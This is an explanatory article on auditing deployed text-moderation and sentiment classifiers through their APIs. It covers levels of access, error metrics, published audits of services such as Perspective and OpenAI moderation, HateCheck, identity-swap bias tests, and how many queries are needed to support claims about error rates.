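# Black-box and white-box access to deployed text classifiers: what outside auditors and defenders can change

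## Classifiers behind an API and the levels of access to them

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. News sites use classifiers to catch abusive comments before they appear, companies use them to separate happy customer reviews from angry ones, and researchers run millions of posts through them to measure how hostile a debate has become. Most of these users did not build the classifier. Another company keeps the model on its own servers, and users reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send a text and get a result back. They can send as much text as the rate limit allows, but they cannot inspect the model's internals. How much they can learn about its faults and do about them depends largely on the kind of access they have.

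Perspective API has one of the longest public records of any such service. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 and has offered it free since then. It scores comments for toxicity and other attributes such as insult, threat and profanity, in 18 languages according to Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reported a peak load of 500 million requests a day and found 241 research papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without publishing a changelog. The service will run only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

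### From a comment to a decision

Suppose a reader of a local news site submits the comment "Only an idiot would believe that bus lanes cut traffic." The site's software sends the comment to the API, along with its language and the attribute to score. The classifier splits the comment into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a neural network that outputs a single number, z. The value of z depends on the network's weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it. The company that trained the model adjusted these weights so that the output matched, as closely as possible, the labels that human annotators had given to a large collection of comments. The classifier then converts z to a score between 0 and 1, typically with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives a score of 0.88 when z is 2.

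After the API returns a score, the site still needs a threshold, the score at or above which it flags a text, and a rule for handling flagged texts. *Toxic Comments* describes one such rule, which Coral, a maker of comment software, built for newsrooms that used Perspective. The default threshold is 0.8. Suppose a reader's comment scores 0.88. She gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. She changes "idiot" to "fool", but the new version scores 0.83, so the software holds it for a moderator, who sees the text with its score and rejects it. Had the second version scored 0.6, it would have been posted without human review. It would also have been posted if the API had taken longer than 300 milliseconds to respond, because Coral's plugin then skips the toxicity check by default.

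Other sites use different thresholds. Discourse, which makes forum software, suggests warning the author at a score of around 0.85 and alerting moderators at 0.9. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation APIs, describes sites that send only the cases near the threshold to a human, and small blogs that might delete whatever scores too high. Jigsaw's research project Conversation AI advised against such automatic deletion, saying the models make too many errors.

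According to *Toxic Bias* (2023), Perspective scores have no absolute meaning, and studies generally pick a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7. A score of 0.88 therefore does not mean that a comment is 88% toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real comment sections. A high score also does not mean severe harm. In an example from Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would find the second sentence more violent.

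### Counting errors

Here are ten invented comments from the same news site, with a human verdict and a score for each.

| Comment | Human verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shut up, you pathetic moron | harmful | 0.96 |
| Only an idiot would believe that bus lanes cut traffic | harmful | 0.88 |
| He called my mother a stupid cow and nobody removed it | harmless | 0.84 |
| Say that to my face and see what happens | harmful | 0.74 |
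| I'm a gay man and I take the number 9 bus | harmless | 0.64 |
| Damn, that's a good plan | harmless | 0.47 |
| The killer argument is the cost | harmless | 0.31 |
| Funny how the thefts began when those immigrants moved in | harmful | 0.22 |
| The 2019 figures show the opposite | harmless | 0.05 |
| The council meets on Tuesday | harmless | 0.03 |

With the threshold at 0.8, the site flags the top three comments. Four measures describe how well that went:

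- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the site flags. It flags one of six, so the FPR is 17%.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that it fails to flag, here two of four, or 50%.
- Recall is one minus the FNR, so also 50%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful: two of three, or 67%.

If the site lowers the threshold to 0.7, it also catches the threat, and recall rises to 75% with no additional false positives. To catch the remark about immigrants, the site would have to lower the threshold to 0.2, which would also flag four of the six harmless comments.

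AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so it does not depend on a threshold. Four harmful and six harmless comments make 24 pairs, and the harmful comment scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Random guessing would give 0.5.

A classifier can have a decent AUC and still make poor decisions. In their 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues ran Perspective on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hateful statements that mostly avoid slurs. The AUC was 0.83, but at the threshold they applied, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its scores put the texts in roughly the right order, but the threshold was far too high for this material.

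Precision also depends on how common harmful comments are. Suppose 10 in 1,000 comments on a site are harmful, and recall stays at 50% and the FPR at one in six. The site then flags 5 harmful comments and 165 harmless ones, and precision drops from 67% to 3%. Test collections that are half harmful, like those in the 2024 audit, therefore overstate precision on an ordinary forum.

### Sentiment, toxicity and hate speech

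What counts as "harmful" in the table depends on what the classifier measures. Sentiment is the feeling that a text expresses, which *Sentiment*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division AWS, classifies as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. Toxicity concerns a comment's effect on a conversation, and Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Hate speech attacks people as members of a group. OpenAI's *Moderation* lists the groups that count, by race, gender, religion, disability and so on, and classifies hatred of other groups, such as chess players, as harassment.

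"The room was filthy and the heating never worked" is a very negative hotel review, but it is neither toxic nor hateful. "Shut up, you pathetic moron" is toxic, but it does not attack anyone for belonging to a group. The remark about the thefts is hateful but contains no rude words, so researchers call it implicit hate speech and classifiers often miss it. These distinctions matter for research as well as moderation. In their review of the Perspective literature, Hartmann and colleagues found studies that used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that the score measures something different.

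### Four levels of access

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from the literature on security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adopts them and adds two of its own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box" access. It argues that auditors need more than query access.

Black-box access lets someone design inputs, send them to a system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, such as embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for the input text) or some of the activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output). White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (how much the output would change if a given number inside the model changed), and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further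 on new examples). Casper and colleagues describe a slightly more limited level, de facto white-box access, where an auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how a company built and deployed the system, including training data, source code, annotation guidelines and internal test results. Someone can have much of this information without being able to query the system. The table lists techniques from Casper and colleagues, adapted to text classifiers.

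| Technique | With a text classifier | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets | Send comments that humans have already labelled and count the errors | Black-box |
| Manual attacks | Write misspelled or coded insults by hand | Black-box |
| Transfer-based attacks | Find wordings that fool a similar open model, then try them on the API | Black-box |
| Gradient-free attacks | Try many rewordings and keep those that flip the result | Black-box |
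| Probability-guided attacks | Swap words one at a time and keep each swap that lowers the score | Grey-box for text generators; for classifiers, any API that returns scores |
| Gradient-based attacks | Calculate which token to change for the largest drop in the score | White-box or de facto white-box |
| Interpretability | Look for the internal features that respond to words like "gay" | White-box or de facto white-box |
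| Fine-tuning | Retrain on examples the classifier got wrong | White-box or de facto white-box |
| Copying the weights | Keep a version running after the company withdraws it | White-box |
| Data evaluation | Count how often "gay" occurs in training comments labelled toxic | Outside-the-box |
| Methodological evaluation | Read what the company told its annotators to label | Outside-the-box |

The probability row fits classifiers poorly because Casper and colleagues had text generators in mind. A text generator normally outputs text, so the probabilities behind the text count as inside information. A moderation API normally outputs scores, so the 2024 auditors called their access black-box. Still, scores reveal much more than labels do. If an auditor replaces "gay" with "tall" in the comment about the number 9 bus and the score falls from 0.64 to 0.20, she can see that one word accounts for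 most of the score. If the API returned only a label at a threshold of 0.8, both versions would come back as "not flagged", and she could not compute an AUC either. An ordinary visitor to the news site sees even less, only whether a comment appears, and cannot tell the classifier's part in that from the moderator's.

Downloadable weights give full white-box access, but they give no outside-the-box access if the company does not publish the training data and guidelines. Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, gives both kinds of access because its makers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions. Perspective shows how much the guidelines can matter. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude *and* likely to drive people away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the annotation scheme let annotators apply the label for either reason alone. An auditor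 with only the weights probably could not have discovered this.

A developer may also document a model without releasing its weights. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) outlines the training data of one such model and gives test results for each category. This is limited outside-the-box access, because nobody outside OpenAI can check the outline against the data.

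### Provider, deployer and external auditor

The provider is the organisation that trains the classifier, hosts it and can change it, such as Jigsaw for Perspective. The deployer calls the classifier and acts on its output, like the news site with the bus-lane comment. An external auditor tests the classifier from outside the provider and reports on it. One organisation can hold two of these roles. OpenAI also uses its moderation model to filter hate speech in ChatGPT, so it is both the provider and a deployer of that model.

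| | Can observe | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Weights, activations, training data, guidelines and internal tests; the texts that customers send, where it stores them | The model, its categories and default flags, and whether the service exists |
| Deployer | Scores for its own traffic; the thread and author behind each comment; its moderators' decisions | The text it sends, the threshold, the action that follows, and which API it uses |
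| External auditor | Scores for any text it sends, often from several providers; published documentation | Its own tests and what it publishes |

Deployers have information that the provider lacks. Perspective scored each text in isolation, but a site's operators know what a comment was replying to and whether a moderator later overruled the flag. They can use this information in a wrapper, which is anything placed around a fixed classifier, such as input cleaning, a second filter or human review. Sending the information back to the provider is less certain to help. Google let Perspective's users submit corrected scores, but Jigsaw decided whether any correction changed the model.

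### Moderation and sentiment APIs in December 2026

Two of the five services in the 2024 audit, Perspective and Azure Content Moderator, are being discontinued. Microsoft will retire Content Moderator on 15 March 2027. Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, uses severity levels instead of yes-or-no classes, and Microsoft's *Harm categories* gives an example sentence for each level. Amazon has closed three features of its Comprehend service to new customers: topic modelling, event detection and a safety check on prompts. The other features remain available, according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, so the toxicity detection described in AWS's *DetectToxicContent* is unaffected.

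Every deployer can apply its own threshold to the numbers it gets back. The last column lists what else the customer can set.

| Provider | Service | What it returns | What the customer can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Perspective API | A score from 0 to 1 for each attribute | Attributes and language |
| OpenAI | Moderation endpoint | An overall flag, plus a flag and a 0–1 score for each of 13 categories | Model version |
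| Microsoft | Azure AI Content Safety | A severity from 0 to 7 for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | A coarser four-step scale, blocklists, custom categories |
| Google Cloud | Text moderation | A 0–1 confidence for each of 16 attributes, from "Toxic" to "Finance" | No model settings |
| AWS | Comprehend toxicity detection | A score for each type of toxic content and one for overall toxicity | No model settings; English only |
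| AWS | Comprehend sentiment | The likeliest of four labels, and a score for each | Language |
| Microsoft | Azure sentiment analysis | A label and scores for the document and each sentence | Language; opinions on single features, such as a hotel's staff |

Google Cloud also has a sentiment service, which returns a score from −1 to 1 and a separate magnitude for the strength of feeling.

Microsoft's custom categories give customers the most control. A customer can upload its own examples and train the service to detect similar content, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. This adds a new category but does not let the customer retrain the built-in hate category, so that category's mistakes remain.

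A smaller problem, raised by a developer in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, is that customers have to guess the cutoff behind each of OpenAI's flags. The developer asked OpenAI to return the cutoff with the result. A deployer can instead apply its own cutoffs to the scores, but OpenAI warns that such rules may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. OpenAI's *Moderations* lets customers request a dated version of the model instead of the latest one. Microsoft now supports only "latest" for Azure sentiment analysis.

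## Measuring a classifier's errors through its API

A deployer that sets its own cutoffs needs to know how often the classifier is wrong, and on what kinds of text. Most providers publish little about this. Of the five services in the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, only Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint came with any performance figures. But an outsider with only black-box access can count errors by scoring texts that people have already labelled, writing hateful sentences alongside harmless near-copies, or swapping one identity term for another and checking whether the score changes.

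### Scoring labelled texts

Labelled texts made up the main part of the 2024 audit, although its roughly five million queries also covered identity swaps and an experiment on which words drive the scores. The auditors sent four English collections to all five services:

- Civil Comments: 50,000 fairly long reader comments, with mostly explicit abuse
- HateXplain: 14,000 short posts, also mostly explicit
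- SBIC (Social Bias Inference Corpus): 33,000 real posts, many of which rely on stereotypes rather than slurs
- ToxiGen: 7,800 statements, with mostly implicit hate

Each service returns its own list of categories, so the auditors reduced each list to one number. They picked the categories closest to what a collection's annotators had labelled and used the highest score among them. They ran the test in March and April 2024 and again in June and July, with consistent results. Each cell below gives the false-positive rate, then the false-negative rate, in per cent.

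| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google text moderation | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | omitted |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

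The table omits OpenAI's result on ToxiGen because the published figures contradict each other. When half the texts in a collection are hateful, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. The error rates for OpenAI imply an accuracy of 81%, but the audit reports 70%.

Each service's error rate depends on the dataset. Amazon missed 8% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments and 52% of those in ToxiGen. Every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, though Perspective flagged only 3% of those in Civil Comments. A deployer who wants to use these numbers has to judge which dataset is most like its own comment section, and may find that none is similar.

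Wrong labels in the test collections also account for a noticeable part of the measured error. Two of the auditors reread about 2,000 of the apparent errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen. They judged 13% of Perspective's false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful after all. They judged 7% to 12% of the false negatives to be harmless, depending on the service, and left many other cases as unclear.

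Even correct labels may describe something other than what the classifier was built to detect. In their review of the Perspective literature, Hartmann and colleagues point out that a good result on a hate-speech benchmark shows how closely the toxicity score tracks hate speech. Toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from Jigsaw's own annotation scheme, so a good result on one often shows only that Perspective reproduces that scheme. The auditor does not learn from either result whether Jigsaw's idea of toxicity is sound.

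Finally, the provider must not have trained on the test texts, which is hard to check from outside. In *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier version of the audit with four services, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) thought Amazon had probably trained on Jigsaw's public comments because its results on them were so good. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also published, and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three collections.

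### Errors by group

The auditors then compared eight groups that hate speech often targets. They used a variant of AUC called pinned AUC. For each group, they built a test set in which half the texts concern that group and the other half are a random draw from the whole collection. A low value means that the classifier ranks hateful and harmless texts poorly once texts about this group are in the mix. These are the values for Civil Comments:

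| Service | Asian | Black | Disabled | Female | Jewish | Latinx | LGBTQIA+ | Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Microsoft | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Perspective | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

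Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective all did worst on texts about LGBTQIA+ and Black people, but the ranking changes with the collection. Three rows of this table show good results for texts about disabled people, yet on SBIC, which has more implicit hate, most services missed a large share of the hate directed at disabled people. Some cells are also based on few texts. For example, the table's collection has only 130 about Latinx people.

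Google's value of 0.45 for disabled people is worse than guessing. On ToxiGen, Google flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half were harmless. The choice of categories may be the cause, since Google's list includes topics such as "Health" and "Religion & belief" as well as harms such as "Insult". If a topic received the highest score, a harmless sentence about a synagogue or a wheelchair would count as flagged. The auditors could not rule out a mistake of their own, but they saw the same pattern with several selections of categories.

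Auditors can also use labelled texts to measure the errors of a filter that returns no scores. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming platform Twitch. The researchers opened private streams, had one bot post more than 107,000 comments from four collections, and used two other bots to record which comments appeared and which AutoMod held back. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall, but only 6.8% of those in the two collections of implicit hate. When the researchers added slurs to messages that had passed, AutoMod removed every one of those messages. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless sentences that used sensitive words to teach or encourage.

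Some of the messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's log. Most of these missing messages contained slurs, and the researchers suspect that an undocumented filter removed them first. They could not confirm this from outside.

### Hateful sentences and their harmless near-copies

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of tests to show which kinds of sentence a classifier gets wrong, which an overall error rate does not show. They collected 59 candidate skills from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and kept 29 for which people broadly agree on the right answer. They dropped humour, for example, because whether a joke is hateful often depends on the reader's values.

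Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and each test covers one form of expression, such as a threat, a slur or a misspelling. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that share words with hateful ones. The researchers wrote templates and filled in the names of seven groups, so that "I hate immigrants" has a counterpart for Muslims, women and so on. Five annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed that sentence and all others from the same template, leaving 3,728 of the 3,901 sentences.

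The tests of Perspective took place in December 2020 and used its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5. The table lists some of the hateful tests beside harmless ones and shows the share of each that Perspective classified correctly.

| Hateful | Correct | Harmless | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate immigrants" | 98.6% | "I love immigrants" | 54.0% |
| Swearing at a group | 100% | Swearing at nobody in particular | 98.0% |
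| Slurs used as insults | 66.0% | Slurs that group members have reclaimed | 28.4% |
| "Immigrant lives do not matter" | 96.4% | "No immigrant deserves to die" | 3.8% |
| "Immigrants are scum" | 98.6% | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 15.6% |

The right half of the table shows that the classifier mostly reacted to hostile words near the name of a group, regardless of how they were used. The left half alone would suggest an excellent classifier. It handled swear words well, so it was not simply matching words against a blocklist. SiftNinja, a commercial competitor, by contrast labelled nearly everything harmless, so it recognised 86.6% of the harmless sentences but only 9.0% of the hateful ones.

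These percentages describe a model from six years ago that Jigsaw has since retrained. They are also not error rates for any real forum, because the researchers decided how many sentences of each kind to write. A failed test shows a deployer that the classifier has a particular weakness, but as Röttger and colleagues say, a pass shows only that the weakness did not appear in these sentences, which average nine words and have no surrounding conversation.

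### Swapping identity terms

Error rates can differ between groups even when a classifier is even-handed. If the texts about Muslims in a collection happen to be harder to judge than those about women, the classifier will make more mistakes on them, and more data will not fix this. An identity swap avoids the problem by changing only the group named in a sentence. The auditor has to assume that both versions should get the same score, but does not need to know what that score is.

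For the 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues matched 34 terms for minority groups with counterparts such as "straight", "Christian" and "white". They compared 25,738 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs made from HateXplain posts, subtracting the score of the minority version from the score of the other. A negative result means that the minority term raises the score. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, a difference of −0.06. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being white is fun" scored 0.33, a difference of +0.12.

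Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores in both sets and at every service. "Gay" had a much larger effect than the broader label "LGBTQ+" (−0.24 on average, against −0.05). Amazon had the strongest effect of all for Muslim and Jewish terms, though only in harmless sentences. Terms for women and Black people made little difference, and Latinx terms usually scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service was the most even overall. The gaps were generally wider in harmless sentences, because a sentence that already scores 0.95 for other reasons has little room to rise.

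Google's classifier had produced many false positives on texts about Muslims, so the auditors expected a large gap between "Muslim" and "Christian", but they did not find one. They suggest that other words in those texts caused the false positives. The topic category "Religion & belief" would also explain the lack of a large gap, because "Christian" is just as religious a word as "Muslim".

The assumption that both versions deserve the same score holds for "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great", but it often fails for real posts. One HateXplain post says that Jews run the government, and the swap turns it into a claim about Christians. Only the original repeats an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, so a good classifier *should* score them differently. Such cases are likely because 97% of the HateXplain pairs with Muslim terms came from posts labelled hateful. The harmless template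 sentences are therefore better evidence of bias. But they contain no terms for disabled people, and HateXplain supplied only 31 pairs with such terms, so the audit could not draw a conclusion about that group.

A swap test and an accuracy test can also give different results without either being wrong. In HateCheck, Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups. A swap test could still find a difference, because HateCheck compares minority groups only with each other, with no "straight" or "Christian" version, and counts only whether a score crosses the threshold. A shift from 0.36 to 0.42 would change the decision at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.5.

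### A test for fraud and bullying

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, applied the near-copy design to Tuteliq Detect, an API that screens messages for fraud and abuse on platforms that include some with young users. ImproveIT Solutions, a machine-learning company, commissioned and funded the study after the API's vendor, Tuteliq AB, engaged it to do so. Tuteliq also gave free access to the API and its test software, and read the manuscript to correct factual errors. According to Tuzhykov, the vendor had no editorial control and paid him nothing. He released the test cases on request but not the API's answers to them, which Tuteliq treats as confidential.

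The test has 2,332 cases in six categories, 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. A case counts as flagged if the API recommends an action such as review by a moderator. These are the results for the 1,410 English cases:

| Category | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud (tricking someone into sending money) | 84.9% | 0.0% |
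| Money-mule recruitment (getting someone to pass on stolen money) | 94.1% | 1.7% |
| Social engineering (manipulating someone into giving access or information) | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0.0% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% |

The false-positive rates were low, even though most of the harmless cases resembled harmful ones. Across all languages, the API flagged 10 of 171 harmless near-copies of harmful cases (5.8%) and 8 of 624 ordinary messages on the same topics, such as a bank's real fraud warning. It flagged none of the other 358 harmless cases, which were educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated chat.

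Recall depended heavily on who wrote the message. The API flagged 95.1% of perpetrators' messages, 89.9% of victims' messages about something still going on, and only 63.6% of third-party reports (68 of 107). A child who writes that a classmate is being blackmailed is therefore much less likely to be flagged than the blackmailer. However, the main test did not use an API option that lets customers declare where a text comes from, such as an abuse-reporting channel. Whether a report *about* harm should count as harmful is also partly a matter of policy. Tuzhykov counted such reports as harmful whenever the harm was still happening, and listed them separately so that others can decide differently.

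Language models wrote all the cases, which makes the recall figures less certain. Recall was 93.6% on text from Claude and 89.5% on text from Gemini, the two models that wrote nearly everything. On 54 English cases from a third model, Qwen, the classifier caught 19 of the 28 harmful ones, or 67.9%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 82%, but even the top of that range is below the results for Claude and Gemini. Tuzhykov had planned a set written by people but ran out of time, so nobody knows which of these numbers is closest to recall on real messages.

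Near-copies are also easy to get wrong. In the first batch, a separate model classified 38 of Gemini's 71 "harmless" near-copies as still containing the harmful element, compared with 4 of Claude's 90. Tuzhykov tightened the instructions and had the cases rewritten. If he had kept the originals, many correct flags would have counted as false positives. He was the only human reviewer.

### How many flags are correct

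Suppose 1% of the messages on a platform are harmful, and the platform uses the social-engineering detector, which has a recall of 92.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3%. Out of 100,000 messages, 1,000 are harmful, and the detector flags 925 of them. It also flags 4,257 of the 99,000 harmless messages. About 18% of the 5,182 flagged messages are therefore harmful.

In general, if p is the share of harmful messages, R the recall and F the false-positive rate,

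precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

The same detector has 96% precision when half the messages are harmful, as in the test set. Its precision falls to 71% when 10% of messages are harmful, 53% when 5% are, and 2% when 0.1% are.

A deployer could put its own p into the formula, but R and F are uncertain too. The 4.3% comes from only 5 false flags among 117 harmless messages, so the true rate for messages of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 9.6%. Combined with the uncertainty in recall, that puts precision anywhere between 8% and 35% if the same 1% of messages are harmful. Three of the six detectors made no false flags in English, but with only around 116 harmless cases per category, their true FPR could still be 3.2%. At that rate, only about one flag in five would be correct, rather than the 100% that zero false flags would imply.

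A larger test set would narrow these ranges, but the main difficulty is that F depends on the mix of harmless messages. Suppose nine in ten harmless messages on the platform are unrelated chat and the rest are ordinary messages about money or accounts. If the API never flags unrelated chat and flags 1.3% of the others, as in Tuzhykov's test, F drops to 0.13% and precision rises from 18% to 88%. However, the test had only 99 unrelated messages, and zero flags among 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%, which would lower precision to 21%. Auditors can't tell from an outside test set which figure applies, because the set's author chose the mix of texts. A deployer can find out by labelling a random sample of its own flagged messages.

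Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did something similar for a whole platform in *HateDay*. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, with equal samples for eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful. They measured classifiers by average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. Across the classifiers and languages, the score was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic hate-speech collections and 9.4% on the random tweets.

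The lower base rate explains much of this drop. A classifier that assigned random scores would have an average precision close to the share of hateful texts, which is 69% for the English HateCheck and 0.7% for the tweets. So the classifiers did much better than chance on real traffic, but they were still not good enough to act alone. Even the best classifier for each language or country had no threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50%. Many of their mistakes involved tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample.

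### Other languages and sentiment

Average precision on the random tweets also varied by language. For Perspective, it was 38% in French, 19% in German and 10% in both English and Arabic. Average precision falls when hate is rarer, and hate was rarer in the English sample than in most others, so these figures don't show that Perspective detects hate best in French.

Translation gives a cleaner comparison because the content stays the same. *Toxic Bias* machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and sent both versions to Perspective in late 2023. The median toxicity score was 0.132 for the German originals and 0.012 for the translations. On average, a site would have removed about four times as many tweets in German as in English. Scores for Italian tweets hardly changed after machine translation, which makes it less likely that translation had toned down the German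 insults. A few exact scores accounted for more than 10% of all German results, which suggests a technical fault, but the study could not locate it from outside.

Classifiers can also miss abuse. The review by Hartmann and colleagues cites a 2021 test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. In Tuzhykov's study, by contrast, language made little difference. Of 238 cases in both English and Ukrainian, the API got 4 right only in English and 7 right only in Ukrainian.

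Functional tests are harder to carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 tests for each except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, one of the categories Perspective handled worst in English, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

Public audits of commercial sentiment APIs seem to be scarce, and recent work mostly tests models directly. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) tested models on 250 positive and 250 negative Japanese product reviews. The multilingual model mDeBERTa classified 231 of the positive reviews correctly but only 211 of the negative ones. If it had only those two labels to choose from, it would label 54% of the reviews positive, when 50% actually are. Claude got 238 and 242 right, a difference that could be due to chance.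 In French, the large language models did better on negative reviews than on positive ones. A company could run the same check on a sentiment API with a few hundred of its own reviews in each language, as long as it counts errors on positive and negative reviews separately.

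## What a limited number of queries can establish

A company can send a few hundred labelled reviews to a sentiment API to find out whether the classifier leans towards one label, but this won't establish that the classifier has no other faults. An auditor needs very different amounts of evidence to claim that a classifier makes a certain mistake, that it makes the mistake at a certain rate, or that it never makes it.

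### One mistake, a rate of mistakes, or none

One query can prove that a mistake exists. If an API flags "No immigrant deserves to die", a saved copy of the response with the date and the model version is enough to prove the error without statistics.

To claim a rate, such as a false positive rate (FPR), an auditor needs a random sample of the texts the claim covers. If the true FPR is around 10%, she needs about 860 harmless texts to estimate it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within one point takes about 3,460, because halving the margin requires four times as many texts. Comparing two groups takes more texts because both rates are uncertain. To estimate the difference between two such FPRs to within two points, she needs about 1,730 harmless texts per group.

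No number of queries can prove that a classifier never makes a mistake, unless the auditor knows something about how it works. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that an auditor can prove misconduct by witnessing it, but would have to probe every possible input to prove its absence. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 sequences of 20 words. The five million queries of the 2024 API audit would cover only a tiny fraction of them.

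Knowing how a model works can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose she knows that a filter flags a comment if and only if it has more than k exclamation marks, and that k is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Sending a comment with 512 exclamation marks rules out half the possible values. After ten queries that each halve the range, she knows k and can predict the filter's decision on any comment, but neural classifiers don't follow such a simple rule.

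### No errors in 117 tries

Three of the detectors in Tuzhykov's fraud test made no false flags in English, yet their true FPR could still be as high as 3.2%. That limit comes from the Wilson interval, a standard way to put limits on a rate. The interval contains every true rate p that is close enough to the observed rate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of texts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If p̂ is zero, squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p ≤ z²(1 − p)/n, and therefore

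p ≤ z²/(n + z²).

With n = 117, about the number of harmless messages for each detector, the upper bound on the false positive rate (FPR) is 3.84/120.84, or about 3.2%. A detector with a true FPR of 3.2% would have roughly a 2% chance of classifying all 117 messages correctly.

| Harmless texts without a false flag | Upper bound on the FPR |
|---|---|
| 117 | 3.2% |
| 381 | 1% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% |
| 38,413 | 0.01% |

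Each additional harmless text that passes without a flag lowers the upper bound on the false-positive rate, but the bound never reaches zero. Even after 3,838 such results, the classifier could still wrongly flag 1,000 comments a day on a forum that receives a million harmless comments daily. The bound also applies only to texts like those in the sample.

### Choosing the next query

The exclamation-mark auditor needed so few queries because she used each answer to choose the next query. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) applied this idea to demographic parity, the difference between the rates at which a model gives two groups a positive decision. For a moderation API, this could be the share of comments about Muslims that it flags minus the share of comments about Christians that it flags. The measure needs no labels, but it ignores whether the flags are correct, so a gap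 may only mean that one set of comments contains more hate.

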